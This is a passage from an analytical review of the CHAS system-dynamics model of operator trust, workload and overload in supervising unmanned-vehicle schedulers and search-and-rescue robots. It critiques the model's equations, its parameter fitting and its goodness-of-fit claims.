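A positive gap means the operator is disappointed. At the start of the mission, the simulated average operator expects 9.8 cells per second, about twice what the vehicles can manage in the model even with the best human help. The vehicles begin at 2.2, so the gap starts at 78%. A fitting program chose 9.8 because it helped the model reproduce the logged data, and nobody had asked the operators what they expected.

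### From the gap to trust

The gap determines how capable the scheduler seems, through an S-shaped curve:

perceived capability = 1 / (1 + e^(12 × (gap − 0.13))).

If the vehicles perform exactly as expected, perceived capability is 83%. It falls to 50% at a gap of 13% and to 12% at a gap of 30%. The S-shaped curve keeps perceived capability between 0 and 100%, however extreme the gap. The shape is also consistent with Lee and See's observation that trust can fall quickly once reliability drops below a certain level. Clare calls the curve "notional" and recommends collecting more data on the link between the gap and perceived capability.

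Trust then moves towards perceived capability:

change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / 410.

The trust time constant is 410 seconds, so trust takes almost seven minutes to cover about two-thirds of the distance to a new level. The simulated average operator starts with 88% trust and a perceived capability near zero. Trust therefore starts to fall immediately, at an initial rate of about 13 percentage points per minute.

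Because trust depends on the gap and not on performance itself, an operator who expects little can trust a poor scheduler. The equations also have a stranger effect. The coverage rate keeps falling as the map fills up, and an expectation that lags behind a falling rate is always slightly too high. Once the starting expectation has worn off, vehicles with a constant search speed leave a lasting gap of

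190 × speed / 4,150.

This is 13% at a speed of 2.9 cells per second and 22% at 4.9. The corresponding perceived capabilities are 49% and 24%. The simulated operator has a lower opinion of vehicles that search faster because they run out of new ground sooner. A real operator can see on the map that little is left to search and may not blame the scheduler for the slowdown.

### From trust to search tasks and replans

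Another S-shaped curve sets the number of search tasks the operator places every two minutes:

search tasks = 1.9 + 6.1 / (1 + e^(8 × (trust − 0.25))).

Clare drew this curve through the search-task rates of operators who had given different satisfaction ratings. Replans follow in a fixed ratio:

replans = 1.1 × search tasks.

The table shows the results at five levels of trust. Its last two columns use the equations for workload and human value added, which are explained below, and exclude any effect of overload.

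| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Replans per two minutes | Share of time spent on both | Human value added (cells per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 8.0 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 22% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 17% | −0.7 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 16% | −0.7 |

The rate of search tasks changes most when trust is low. A fall in trust from 100% to 75% adds about one search task every twenty minutes, while a fall from 50% to 25% adds more than twenty in the same time.

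An earlier version of CHAS modelled the operator's decision to intervene in more detail. A "desire to make a schedule change" built up while the operator was disappointed, triggered an intervention when it crossed a threshold, and then returned to zero. This resembled the threshold in Gao and Lee's model. Clare replaced this mechanism with the direct link from trust because the simpler version matched search tasks and replans better and matched coverage and utilization equally well. The change removed twelve parameters and added four for the new curve.

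### What a search task is worth

Clare assigned a value to search tasks by finding the constant search speed that best reproduced the coverage of each group of missions and subtracting 2.9 from that speed.

| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Best-fitting speed | Human value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | 2.38 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| All | 2.90 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| High coverage | 4.42 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

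Operators in the low-coverage missions thus appear to have made the search slower than it would have been without them. Clare fitted an S-shaped curve to the three points:

effect of search tasks = −1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−2.4 × (search tasks − 2.85))).

The result is limited to between −1 and +2 cells per second, which keeps the coverage rate from becoming negative. The curve is very steep where it crosses zero, at about 2.6 search tasks every two minutes. Going from 2.35 to 3.35 tasks raises the effect from −0.3 to +1.3, which makes the whole search about 60% faster.

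The evidence for such a steep curve is weak. The curve has four adjustable parameters but was fitted to only three data points, and one of those points is an average that includes the missions used for the other two. The low and high groups were also defined by their coverage, so any other cause of high or low coverage is counted as an effect of search tasks.

The curve does not fit the obedient operator either. That operator placed no search tasks and by definition added zero value, but the curve gives a value of almost −1 for no search tasks. If a simulated operator's trust stayed at 100%, the vehicles would cover only about 47% of the map, compared with 56% under the obedient operator. Low performers may have slowed the search in other ways, for example by favouring target tracking as their orders required. In CHAS, the whole loss comes from a shortage of search tasks, which makes complete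 trust look more harmful than it was in the one mission that tested it.

Human value added becomes negative once trust rises above about 51%, but trust settles at 83% when performance exactly meets the operator's expectations. Together, the curves imply that the simulated operator adds value only if a gap of about 13% remains between expectations and performance, with performance the lower of the two.

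### Workload and overload

Utilization is the time spent on search tasks and replans plus the time spent on everything else:

utilization = other work + (2.8 × search tasks + 6.5 × replans) / 120.

Placing a search task takes 2.8 seconds on average, and a replan takes 6.5. The model divides by 120 to convert seconds per two minutes into a share of time. With 1.1 replans for each search task, one search task takes about ten seconds in total, including more than seven seconds of replanning.

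Other work consists of identifying targets, approving strikes and answering chat messages. In the experiment, it took up 39% of operators' time in the first two minutes and 10% in the last two. The share rose briefly after ten minutes, when new rules allowed operators to destroy hostile targets. CHAS models the share as a straight line falling from 30% to 6%, which accounts for 72% of the variation but underestimates the share at the start.

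The overload factor then scales down the effect of search tasks:

human value added = effect of search tasks × overload factor.

| Utilization | 0% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload factor | 1.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Between these points, the model draws straight lines.

The average operator's settings rarely lead to overload. At the start of the mission, utilization passes 70% only if trust is below about 26%. In the last three minutes, it stays below 70% even if trust is zero, because so little other work is left.

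### A drop in coverage, step by step

Suppose the vehicles have been covering two new cells per second, the operator expects that rate, and trust has settled at 83%. Ten minutes into the mission, the vehicles start retracing their paths and the coverage rate halves. For simplicity, assume the rate then stays at one cell per second, even though the operator's response could improve it. The table shows the results for the simulated average operator.

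| Minutes after the drop | Perceived rate | Expected rate | Gap | Perceived capability | Trust | Search tasks per two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 83% | 83% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 6% | 71% | 82% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.92 | 18% | 35% | 78% | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.78 | 27% | 16% | 71% | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 30% | 12% | 63% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.48 | 28% | 14% | 56% | 2.37 |

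Little happens in the first minute because the operator has barely noticed the drop. The gap is widest after about four minutes. It then starts to close because the operator is getting used to the slower search, even though the vehicles are performing no better. Trust keeps falling because it is still well above perceived capability.

After five minutes, trust has fallen by 27 percentage points, but the operator places only about 0.4 more search tasks every two minutes. Replans rise from 2.2 to 2.6. Placing search tasks and replanning together take up 20% of the operator's time, up from 16%, but total utilization falls from 34% to 32% because other work declines from 18% to 12%. Human value added improves from −0.7 to −0.3 cells per second but remains negative, so the operator is still slowing the search a quarter of the mission after the drop began to matter.

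The settings for the high-coverage missions give a very different response. The table compares the values Clare used for each group.

| Setting | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 88% | 91% | 26% |
| Trust time constant (seconds) | 410 | 445 | 60 |
| Initial expected performance (cells per second) | 9.8 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Time to adjust expectations (seconds) | 190 | 220 | 220 |
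| Delay in perceiving performance (seconds) | 150 | 220 | 210 |
| Replans per search task | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Time per replan (seconds) | 6.5 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

If an operator with the high-coverage settings also starts at 83% trust and meets the same drop, trust falls to 23% in five minutes. Over that time, search tasks rise from 2.0 to 5.1 every two minutes and replans from 1.8 to 4.6. Utilization rises from 29% to 41%, and human value added from −0.7 to +2.0 cells per second. This operator notices the drop later than the average operator does, so the faster response comes from the much shorter trust time constant.

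The difference between the groups fits Clare's hypothesis that high performers reach a suitable level of trust sooner, but is weak evidence for it. Only the time per replan comes directly from measurements. The fitting program adjusted the other six settings until no small change brought the simulation closer to the logged coverage, utilization, search tasks and replans, so quite different settings might have matched equally well. Clare also suggests that low performers were slower to notice changes because they managed their attention less well, but their fitted delay is only ten seconds longer than the high performers'.

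### Replanning takes time but has no benefit

In CHAS, human value added depends only on search tasks. Replans appear in only one other equation, for utilization, where they use up the operator's time, so the ideal simulated operator would place search tasks and never replan. In OPS-USERS, however, an operator who never replanned would gain nothing from placing search tasks.

Clare found this problem while testing the model with extreme inputs. Cutting the number of replans per search task to nearly zero slightly reduced workload and left coverage essentially unchanged. Clare acknowledged that real performance would have suffered and listed a better model of replanning as future work.

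Because the ratio is fixed, the simulated replan rate is the search-task rate multiplied by a constant and adds no further information. The model also leaves out whether the operator accepts the new schedule, so rejecting every proposal gives the same simulated mission as accepting them all.

### Overload can improve a bad operator's results

The overload factor moves human value added towards zero, which reduces both the benefit from a helpful operator and the harm from a harmful one. For example, a simulated operator with complete trust slows the search to about 2.2 cells per second. If chat messages and targets pile up until utilization reaches 100%, human value added becomes zero and the search speeds up by a third, to 2.9 cells per second. In practice, an overloaded operator could just as well make more mistakes, and Clare left open whether the overload curve should go below zero for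 this reason.

Stopping the operator's contribution at zero also limits the damage from overload. Clare compared two simulations that differed only in the amount of other work, one with utilization near 50% and one with utilization always above 75%. In the busier simulation, overload began to outweigh the benefit of extra search tasks after about 150 seconds, at a utilization of about 80%. The operator placed more and more of these tasks with less and less effect. But final coverage was only moderately lower, because a helpful operator who becomes overloaded can at worst contribute nothing, and the vehicles still search at 2.9 cells per second. Rudolph and Repenning's crew had no comparable minimum performance, so their backlog could grow without limit.

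### Busy operators do not rely on the scheduler more

An operator with too much to do might leave the scheduler alone to save time. In Clare's later experiment, one operator wrote that it was "easier to just trust" the scheduler when a lot was happening. Clare points out that operators in this situation may rely on the scheduler more without trusting it more.

CHAS has no direct link from workload to either one. The overload loop links them indirectly, but it works in the opposite direction when the operator has been helping, because slower search leads the operator to place more search tasks, whereas a real operator under the same pressure might place fewer.

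The simulated operator can also do more work than there is time for, because the model caps utilization at 100% but does not limit search tasks or replans to match. When Clare multiplied the number of replans per search task by ten, the operator had to do more than 140 seconds of scheduling work in every 120 seconds. Utilization stayed at 100%, coverage dropped, and the operator responded by placing still more search tasks.

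## How well the model reproduced missions on the same simulator

Clare fitted the model to two sets of logged missions, first the 60 used to build it and then those from a faster, busier experiment on the same simulator. The simulated coverage followed the real coverage closely in both sets, but a formula that leaves out trust fits about as well. The model reproduced replanning much less accurately in the first set, and in the second it took the replan rate as an input.

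### Fitting the 60 missions

Clare fitted the model separately to the averages of all 60 missions, the low-coverage missions and the high-coverage missions. Each simulation had to match coverage at 20 points in the mission, and utilization, search tasks and replans at 10 points each.

Vensim's fitting program started from a rough fit and could adjust six settings for each group: the initial values of trust and expected performance, the three delays, and the number of replans per search task.

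The table shows the R² for each output.

| Output | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Utilization | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Search tasks | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Replans | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The closer an output is to the operator's own decisions, the worse the fit.

In the fitted settings, good and poor missions differ mostly in trust, which starts much lower and changes much faster in the high-coverage group. The low-coverage group also starts with lower expectations, which Clare suggests made these operators content with a poor search.

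### Coverage without any trust

The formula for coverage at a constant search speed has one adjustable number and does not model the operator. The table compares the coverage it gives after 20 minutes with the actual coverage, using the speeds that Clare had already fitted.

| Missions | Constant speed | Calculated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 missions | 3.6 | 64.7% | 61.7% |
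| High coverage | 4.9 | 75.8% | 76.6% |

For all missions, the full model's final value is 1.6% too high and the formula's is about 5% too high. For the high-coverage missions, the formula is closer, at about 1% too low compared with 2.7% for the full model.

R² hardly helps to choose between them. The constant speed for the low-coverage missions is 2.4, which gives a final coverage of 50.0%. Over ten two-minute intervals, the curves for speeds of 2.4 and 4.9 are 20 percentage points apart on average and 26 points apart at the end. Yet the R² between the two curves is 0.99, higher than any of the three coverage scores for CHAS, so a simulation of the worst operators would score very well as a model of the best ones. The R² is this high because it is a squared correlation and both curves rise quickly and then flatten.

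The simulated coverage for all missions is typically off by 5.4 percentage points. The average operator beat the obedient operator by 5.5 points, so the typical error is about as large as the whole human contribution the model is supposed to explain.

Most of this error is systematic. In all three groups, the simulated vehicles cover too little ground for much of the early part of the mission and then cover it too fast near the end. Clare suspects that the coverage equation is too simple for the early part. The constant-speed formula supports this suspicion, because it has no trust loop and still overshoots at the end when set to the single speed that best fits all missions.

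The model also contained the differences in coverage between the groups before the fitting began, because Clare had used the same constant speeds to draw the curve for the value of search tasks. When the fitted settings produce roughly the right number of search tasks for a group, the curve gives roughly that group's speed.

The coverage fit stayed the same even after large changes to the theory of the operator. In one version of the model, Clare removed the effect of unassigned tasks and the threshold for intervening. In another, Clare removed a module that made operators replan faster with practice.

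Reproducing the differences between individual missions is a harder test. Clare fitted the model separately to each of the 60 missions, this time with nine adjustable settings, and the average R² for the coverage curves was 0.968. But when Clare compared final coverage across the missions, the simulated values accounted for only 54% of the variation in the real ones. If one mission covered ten points more than another, its simulated coverage was higher by about seven and a half points on average. The constant-speed formula could match every mission's final coverage exactly with one setting per mission, though it would not also have to match the operator's actions.

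Part of the shortfall comes from the limit on human value added. Because the operator can add at most about two cells per second, no choice of the nine settings can bring final coverage above about 76%. The high-coverage missions averaged 76.6%, so at least some of them had higher coverage than the model can produce.

### Workload, search tasks and replans

Simulated utilization falls during the mission, so its general shape is right. Much of that fall comes from the straight line that represents other work, which Clare fitted to the logs of the same missions. The R² is lowest, at 0.50, for the set of all missions, mainly because the line is too low at the start.

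Search tasks and replans depend much more on the trust loop. Across all missions, the simulated search tasks have an R² of 0.40. With ten intervals, two unrelated random series would reach an R² at least this high about one time in twenty, and a model with six adjustable parameters is more likely to reach it by chance. The simulation still follows the gradual rise in search tasks during the mission and some of the swings. For the low-coverage missions, the R² is 0.01.

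The model reproduced replans less well, with an R² below 0.05 in all three groups. Two unrelated series of ten random numbers have an average R² of 0.11. Adjusting the sixth setting, the number of replans per search task, cannot raise R², because it multiplies every simulated value by the same amount. This changes the average number of replans but not the correlation.

The model can also be compared with a constant replan rate equal to the group's average for the whole mission. Clare divides each error into bias, differences in variability and mismatched timing. Together with R², these figures can be used to set limits on how much the real replan rates varied.

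| Replans per two minutes | All missions | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the model | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Typical error of a constant rate (at most) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The constant rate, which involves no theory of timing, reproduces the timing of replans more accurately than the trust loop in every group. For search tasks, the model is more accurate across all missions combined, at 0.33 compared with 0.37 or more, but the constant rate is more accurate for the low-coverage missions.

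Clare acknowledges that the link from search tasks to replans is very simplistic, but argues that the model captures the most important features, namely that high performers intervene more than low performers and that the rates show the main swings. Clare attributes the remaining fluctuations to differences between people, and adds that small changes in utilization may not reflect real changes in mental workload.

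This is a reasonable way to judge a model meant for comparing designs. A designer may only need to know whether a change would raise replanning from three per interval to five, and the simulated averages are good enough for that. The typical percentage error is 10 to 13% for both search tasks and replans. R² can also be low for a nearly flat series even when the errors are small, because there is little variation to explain.

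But the changes in replanning were more than noise. In Clare's comparison of the high- and low-coverage missions, the replan rate changed significantly during the mission (p = 0.005), as did the rate of search tasks (p = 0.009). The simulation did not reproduce the change in the replan rate.

Clare fitted each group separately, so the model's match to the difference between the groups is also weaker evidence than it might seem. The program could lower one operator's trust until that operator placed enough search tasks, then set the ratio that gave the right number of replans. Fitting the model to each operator's first mission and predicting the second would have tested it.

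Clare also ran 1,000 simulations with randomly varied values for four settings, including the time per replan and the number of replans per search task. The real averages for all four outputs generally fell within the middle half of the simulated results. This standard is lenient because the spread reflects how much one operator differs from another, while an average of 60 missions varies much less. The real average can therefore fall well inside the range even if the typical simulated mission is wrong.

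### A faster and busier mission

The second data set comes from an experiment by Clare and Cummings in which 31 other operators each ran two ten-minute missions. The vehicles travelled five times as fast as before, there were 20 targets instead of ten, and operators received 71% more chat messages. The software prompted them to look at a new schedule every 30 seconds in one mission and every 45 seconds in the other. Operators spent about 45% of their time identifying targets, approving strikes and answering messages.

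Clare's only change to the model's structure was to enter the replan rate as a constant for each condition, because prompts now came at fixed times and the rate no longer depended on search tasks. The model therefore made no prediction about replanning. Its simulated replan rate is a flat line, with an R² of zero.

| Output | 30-second prompts | 45-second prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.94 | 0.96 |
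| Utilization | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Search tasks | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Replans | Input | Input |

The model scored better on search tasks than on any other operator decision on this simulator. With both 30-second and 45-second prompts, operators placed many search tasks at first and fewer as the mission approached its midpoint. The rate then rose sharply only with 30-second prompts, and the simulation reproduced this difference.

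The more freely the model could adapt, the less its good fit counts as evidence. A ten-minute mission has only five two-minute intervals, and the fitting program still had up to five settings to adjust. In the text, Clare mentions new values for the vehicles' search speed and for other work, but the parameter tables also show different values for seven settings of the S-shaped curves. At the steepest point of the changed curve linking trust to search tasks, a one-point fall in trust now adds about 0.7 search tasks every two minutes, six times as many as before. The good fit shows that a delayed trust loop can produce this pattern, but not that the loop fitted to the first 60 missions would have predicted it.

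The model reproduced utilization less well than the R² of 0.37 suggests. With 30-second prompts, the operators' actual utilization rose slightly in the first half of the mission and then fell, while the simulated utilization fell and then rose. A squared correlation is positive even when two curves move in opposite directions, so the R² probably reflects an inverse relationship rather than agreement. Clare attributes the poor fit to the model's use of straight lines for other work, which actually rose and fell.

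### Whether equal performance is evidence of overload

Coverage did not differ significantly between operators with 30-second prompts and those with 45-second prompts. With 30-second prompts, operators were more than 70% busy for almost the whole mission, while with 45-second prompts they passed that level only briefly at the start. Clare takes this as support for the cognitive overload loop. Operators with 30-second prompts intervened more, but because they were overloaded, the extra interventions did not increase coverage. This matches the simulation, where the overload factor is lower for these operators during most of the mission.

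The simulation could hardly have shown anything else. Clare estimated that the faster vehicles would search at 30 cells per second without guidance, but left the limits on human value added at −1 and +2. The whole range of human skill, from the most harmful operator to the most helpful, therefore changes the search speed only from 29 to 32. After ten minutes, the coverage equation gives:

| Human value added | Search speed | Final coverage |
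|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29 | 98.5% |
| 0 (complete overload) | 30 | 98.7% |
| +2 | 32 | 99.0% |

If overload eliminated the largest possible human contribution for the entire mission, final coverage would fall by about a third of a percentage point. Coverage differs by at most four points between the best and worst operators at any time in the mission, and the model's typical coverage error is seven or eight points. Coverage would therefore have been nearly equal in the two conditions whether or not the overload loop worked.

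The real missions also left little room for a difference. The simulation overestimated the final area searched by about 3%, so the real averages were roughly 96%. Operators who have already searched nearly the whole map cannot gain much by intervening more, whether or not they are overloaded.

Replanning rates also differed less between the two conditions than the prompt rates did. Replanning once per prompt would mean 4 replans every two minutes with 30-second prompts and 2.7 in the other condition, but the rates Clare entered into the model were 5.1 and 4.5. Operators with 30-second prompts also spent slightly less time on each replan. As a result, replanning took up about 12% of the simulated operator's time in both conditions and contributed almost nothing to the difference in workload.

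Better evidence of harm comes from an earlier experiment with three replanning rates, described in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010). Rapid replanning could cause high workload and, eventually, worse performance. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare et al.) likewise reports that more frequent prompts raised workload and worsened performance in an experiment where operators could also replan whenever they wanted.

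Even there, overload may not be the whole explanation. Cummings and colleagues link poor performance to operators who ignored the software's prompts and imposed their own rapid replans. This raised the operators' workload and also kept the vehicle network from working at full capacity. In CHAS, frequent replanning can make an operator too busy to be useful, but it cannot disrupt the vehicles directly.

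### Whether the data can identify the settings

A fitted setting is informative only if other values would have fitted noticeably worse. Five of the six settings involve quantities that nobody recorded. Three of these are delays, and the other two are the starting values of trust and expected performance. Only the sixth setting, the ratio of replans to search tasks, can be checked directly against the logs.

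The fitted trust levels add little information beyond the number of search tasks, because the same curve links the two for every group in the 60 missions. On that curve, the high-coverage average of 4.42 search tasks every two minutes corresponds to a trust of 29%, and the low-coverage average of 2.38 corresponds to 56%. If high performers had placed more search tasks for some other reason, such as watching the map more closely, the fitting program would still have assigned them low trust.

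A difference in one setting can also offset a difference in another. For example, two simulated operators might both see the vehicles covering a steady 2.2 new cells per second. The first initially expects 9.8 cells per second and has an adjustment time of 190 seconds, as in the fit to all missions. The second initially expects only 6 but has an adjustment time of 244 seconds. For both, the perceived performance gap shrinks to 13% after about ten minutes. With all other settings equal, their trust at that point differs by about three percentage points and their search tasks by about 0.3 every two minutes. The model's typical error for search tasks is 0.33, so the logs would not be enough to distinguish these operators reliably.

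The fits to individual missions suggest that this is a serious problem. The fitted trust time constants range from 1 second, which makes trust follow the operator's current view almost immediately, to 1,200 seconds, the length of the entire mission. Their standard deviation is 478 seconds, compared with about 350 if they were spread evenly over that range, so many of the estimates must lie near the two ends. The estimates of the delay in perceiving performance show the same pattern. People may differ a great deal, but estimates also cluster at the ends of the allowed range when the data only weakly constrain them.

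The individual fits also disagree with the fit to the average of the same 60 missions.

| Setting | Fit to the average mission | Average of 60 individual fits |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 88% | 66% |
| Initial expected performance (cells per second) | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| Trust time constant (seconds) | 410 | 529 |
| Time to adjust expectations (seconds) | 190 | 552 |
| Delay in perceiving performance (seconds) | 150 | 468 |

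The two columns need not match exactly, because the model is nonlinear and averaging smooths out sudden changes in behaviour. But an operator with a perception delay of two and a half minutes is very different from one with a delay of nearly eight. A designer who wanted to know whether a better display could speed up an operator's perception would get a different answer depending on which column they used.

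The busier experiment gives another reason for doubt. The same 31 people ran both of its missions, but the fitted time to adjust expectations was 235 seconds when prompts came every 30 seconds and 60 seconds when they came every 45. The fitted trust time constants were 1,550 and 2,000 seconds, roughly four to five times the value for the average of the first 60 missions. The steeper search-task curve may explain much of that increase. A steep curve magnifies small changes in trust, so trust that changes slowly can produce much the same search tasks as faster-changing trust with a gentler curve.

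Clare also tested the effect of each setting by raising and lowering it by 10%. The largest effects came from how fast the vehicles search on their own and the midpoint of the curve for the value of search tasks, and neither setting is among the six. Of the settings that describe the operator's state and delays, initial trust and the time to adjust expectations mattered most, but each changed final coverage by only about 3%. Clare presents this as a strength, because a small error in estimating a setting has little effect on simulated coverage. It also means that coverage data can do little to correct such an error.

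Requiring the model to use the same delays for the 31 operators in both of their missions would have narrowed the possibilities without new data. If a single set of delays had reproduced both the late rise in search tasks with 30-second prompts and the lack of a rise with 45-second prompts, the good fit would have been much stronger evidence for the trust loop.

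## The same idea applied to search-and-rescue robots

Clare also wanted to know whether the trust and overload loops would work for a task other than the one in OPS-USERS. In 2013, members of the Humans and Automation Laboratory fitted two versions of the model to the lab's data from an experiment with simulated rescue robots. Gao and colleagues presented a simple version at a symposium in March, and Clare included a more detailed one in the thesis a few months later. Both versions match the number of victims found very closely, but they produce quite different patterns of trust over time for the same operators.

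### Two operators and 24 robots

Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli designed the experiment to study teamwork and describe it in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012). Forty-eight people worked in pairs. After 15 minutes of training, each pair ran three 25-minute trials in which 24 robots searched a simulated building for 34 victims. The building was the same in each trial, but the victims were in different places.

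The robots planned their own routes while the operators watched small video feeds from the robots' cameras. When an operator spotted a victim, they selected the robot, drove it by hand to bring the victim back into view, and marked the victim's position on a map. A mark counted if it was within a metre of the victim. Operators could also take over a robot to send it somewhere unexplored, but each could drive only one robot at a time.

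In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots, and in the other half the two people shared all 24. The software behaved differently in each of the three trials. In one trial, it did not intervene. In another, it suggested moving on when an operator had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In the remaining trial, it made the same suggestion and then switched the operator to a different robot five seconds later. The order of these conditions varied between pairs.

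In the experiment reported in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), the robots' path planner searched for the route that would reveal the most new information. It gave no credit for revisiting a place but allowed backtracking. In interviews afterward, many operators complained that robots kept returning to places they had already searched while leaving others unexplored, and said the planner could not be trusted.

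### Why operators drove more in later trials

Operators spent more time driving robots by hand in later trials than in earlier ones (p < 0.001). Gao and colleagues concluded from this and the interviews that operators had lost trust in the planner. The test treated the 144 individual records as independent, although each person supplied three of them. The interviews still make some loss of trust believable.

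Practice could also explain the increase. The number of victims found also depended on the order of the trials, which Gao and colleagues attributed to learning in their original analysis. By the third trial, operators had used the controls for more than an hour and had already seen the building twice, so driving a robot to a neglected room was easier than before, regardless of how much they trusted the planner.

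Operators also drove the robots manually most of the time, rather than only occasionally in response to a bad route. Those with their own robots drove for an average of 1,167 seconds (78%) of each 1,500-second trial, and those who shared robots drove for 1,055 seconds (70%). The difference was significant (p = 0.001) even though both types of team used the same planner. The 30-second prompts also made operators drive more often and for shorter periods. The trust model includes neither the team arrangement nor the prompts.

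### Light, moderate and heavy use of manual driving

To see how driving related to performance, Gao and colleagues counted each operator's driving actions per minute and averaged them over five-minute windows. They then grouped trials with similar patterns. Three of the six groups contained only seven trials in total, so Gao and colleagues dropped these and kept the other three, which had low, medium and high rates of manual driving.

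The low group found significantly fewer victims than the other two (p < 0.001). The high group drove much more than the medium group but did not find significantly more victims. Operators who drove more reported more time pressure on a standard workload questionnaire (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly in overall workload or on any of the questionnaire's other five scales.

Clare had grouped the OPS-USERS missions by their results, which made it hard to tell whether search tasks caused good coverage. Grouping the rescue trials by what the operators did avoids that problem, but the number of victims an operator noticed could still affect how much they drove, because marking a victim usually took some driving. The low group may have found fewer victims partly because they drove too little, but they may also have driven less partly because they noticed fewer victims.

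The groups also consist of trials rather than people, so the same person could be in the low group in their first trial and the high group in their last. A model that gives each group its own type of trust therefore describes how people behaved in a trial, which may not reflect a lasting difference between people.

### A model with two loops

The symposium version has a trust loop and an overload loop. It calculates how fast the robots find victims in the same way that CHAS calculates the coverage rate. The simulated operator compares the current rate with an expected one:

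perceived capability = victims found per second / expected victims found per second.

Trust follows with a delay, and lower trust leads to more manual driving. The model divides the amount of driving by a base amount and multiplies the result by an overload effect to get the human value added. It also converts driving directly into workload, and workload above 70% triggers overload.

The operator's expectation never changes in this version, so it has no equivalent of the expectations adjustment loop in CHAS. Operators also notice performance without delay. After fitting the model to all operators, Gao and colleagues changed only initial trust and the trust time constant to represent the three groups. They looked for values that fit well, assuming that people who rarely drove trusted the planner more and changed their minds more slowly.

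The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between trust and perceived capability that would close in one 25-minute trial if perceived capability stayed constant. This share is 1 − e^(−1,500/τ), where τ is the trust time constant in seconds.

| Manual driving | Initial trust | Trust time constant | Share of the gap closed in one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 1,800 s | 57% |
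| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 34% |
| Low | 95% | 5,400 s | 24% |

Trust changes so slowly in this version that its starting value largely determines how much the simulated operator drives, and the time constant controls how quickly that amount changes. With one setting for the height of a curve and another for its slope, a model can match almost any gentle trend, including the steady increase in the medium group.

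The fixed expectation can cause such an increase even when the planner is not at fault. Once the robots have found half the victims, perceived capability halves even if they search as well as before, so trust falls and the simulated operator drives more. Similarly, the simulated operator in CHAS blames the scheduler when unsearched ground runs out.

### A better fit with a different history of trust

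For the thesis, Clare adapted the full CHAS model to the same data. This version restores the delay in noticing performance and lets expectations change. It replaces search tasks with manual driving and omits replanning because the rescue simulator has no separate step for it. Clare estimated new curves for the effects of trust and driving, then used Vensim's fitting program, which could adjust five settings for each group instead of two: initial trust, initial expectations and the three delays.

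| Manual driving | Initial trust | Trust time constant | Share of the gap closed in one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 165 s | almost 100% |
| Medium | 80% | 466 s | 96% |
| Low | 80% | 10,000 s | 14% |

Operators in the high group distrust the planner from the start in the symposium version, but in the thesis version they begin with as much trust as everyone else and lose most of it almost immediately. Calculated from Clare's equations, their trust falls from 80% to about 20% in the first five minutes. A designer who believed the symposium version might try to raise these operators' trust before the mission, while one who believed the thesis version would concentrate on the mission's opening minutes.

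The trust time constants differ just as much. The high group's is eleven times longer in the symposium version than in the thesis, while the low group's is about half as long. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the two versions calculate perceived capability differently and a time constant has meaning only within its own model. But the time constants cannot be treated as measurements of how quickly these people's trust changed.

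The thesis version fits manual driving much better, as the table shows. "Typical error" is the root mean square error, in the model's units of driving actions.

| Measure | Version | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for manual driving | Symposium | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| | Thesis | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Typical error for manual driving | Symposium | 42.8 | 25.6 | 33.5 |
| | Thesis | 16.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
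| Error in final number of victims | Symposium | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| | Thesis | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The low group shows that R² can miss a large improvement in fit. Its R² hardly rises, yet the typical error falls by 80%, because the symposium version had put the whole curve at the wrong height. Gao and colleagues defend the low R² by pointing out that these operators' driving barely changed during a trial, so a model should not try to copy the small fluctuations. This is fair, but a nearly flat line is also no evidence of a trust loop. Clare's simulated operator in this group has a time constant of almost three hours, so their trust hardly changes.

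The high group's data give more support to a model with feedback. These operators' driving rises quickly, overshoots and then declines slowly, and the thesis version of the model reproduces this pattern. It does so with a fitted delay of 240 seconds in noticing performance, compared with 30 seconds for the other two groups. It seems unlikely that the people who intervened most were eight times slower to notice how the search was going. A long delay is a standard way to make a feedback loop overshoot, and the fitting program may have arrived at 240 seconds only because that value reproduced the overshoot.

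The fitted expectations are hard to believe too. All three groups start out expecting 0.041 victims per second. At that rate, the robots would find all 17 victims in one operator's share in seven minutes. Without help, the simulated robots begin at about a quarter of the expected rate, and even the best operator can only raise them to about half of it.

Modelling driving more accurately did little to improve the model's fit to performance. Over the whole trial, the typical error in victims found rose slightly in the high group, from 0.23 to 0.27, and rose in the medium group from 0.35 to 0.46. It fell in the low group from 0.84 to 0.72. R² for victims found was at least 0.985 in every case, as expected for a total that can only rise. A model can therefore match the victim count even if it is badly wrong about how much operators intervene.

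### Whether heavy driving caused overload

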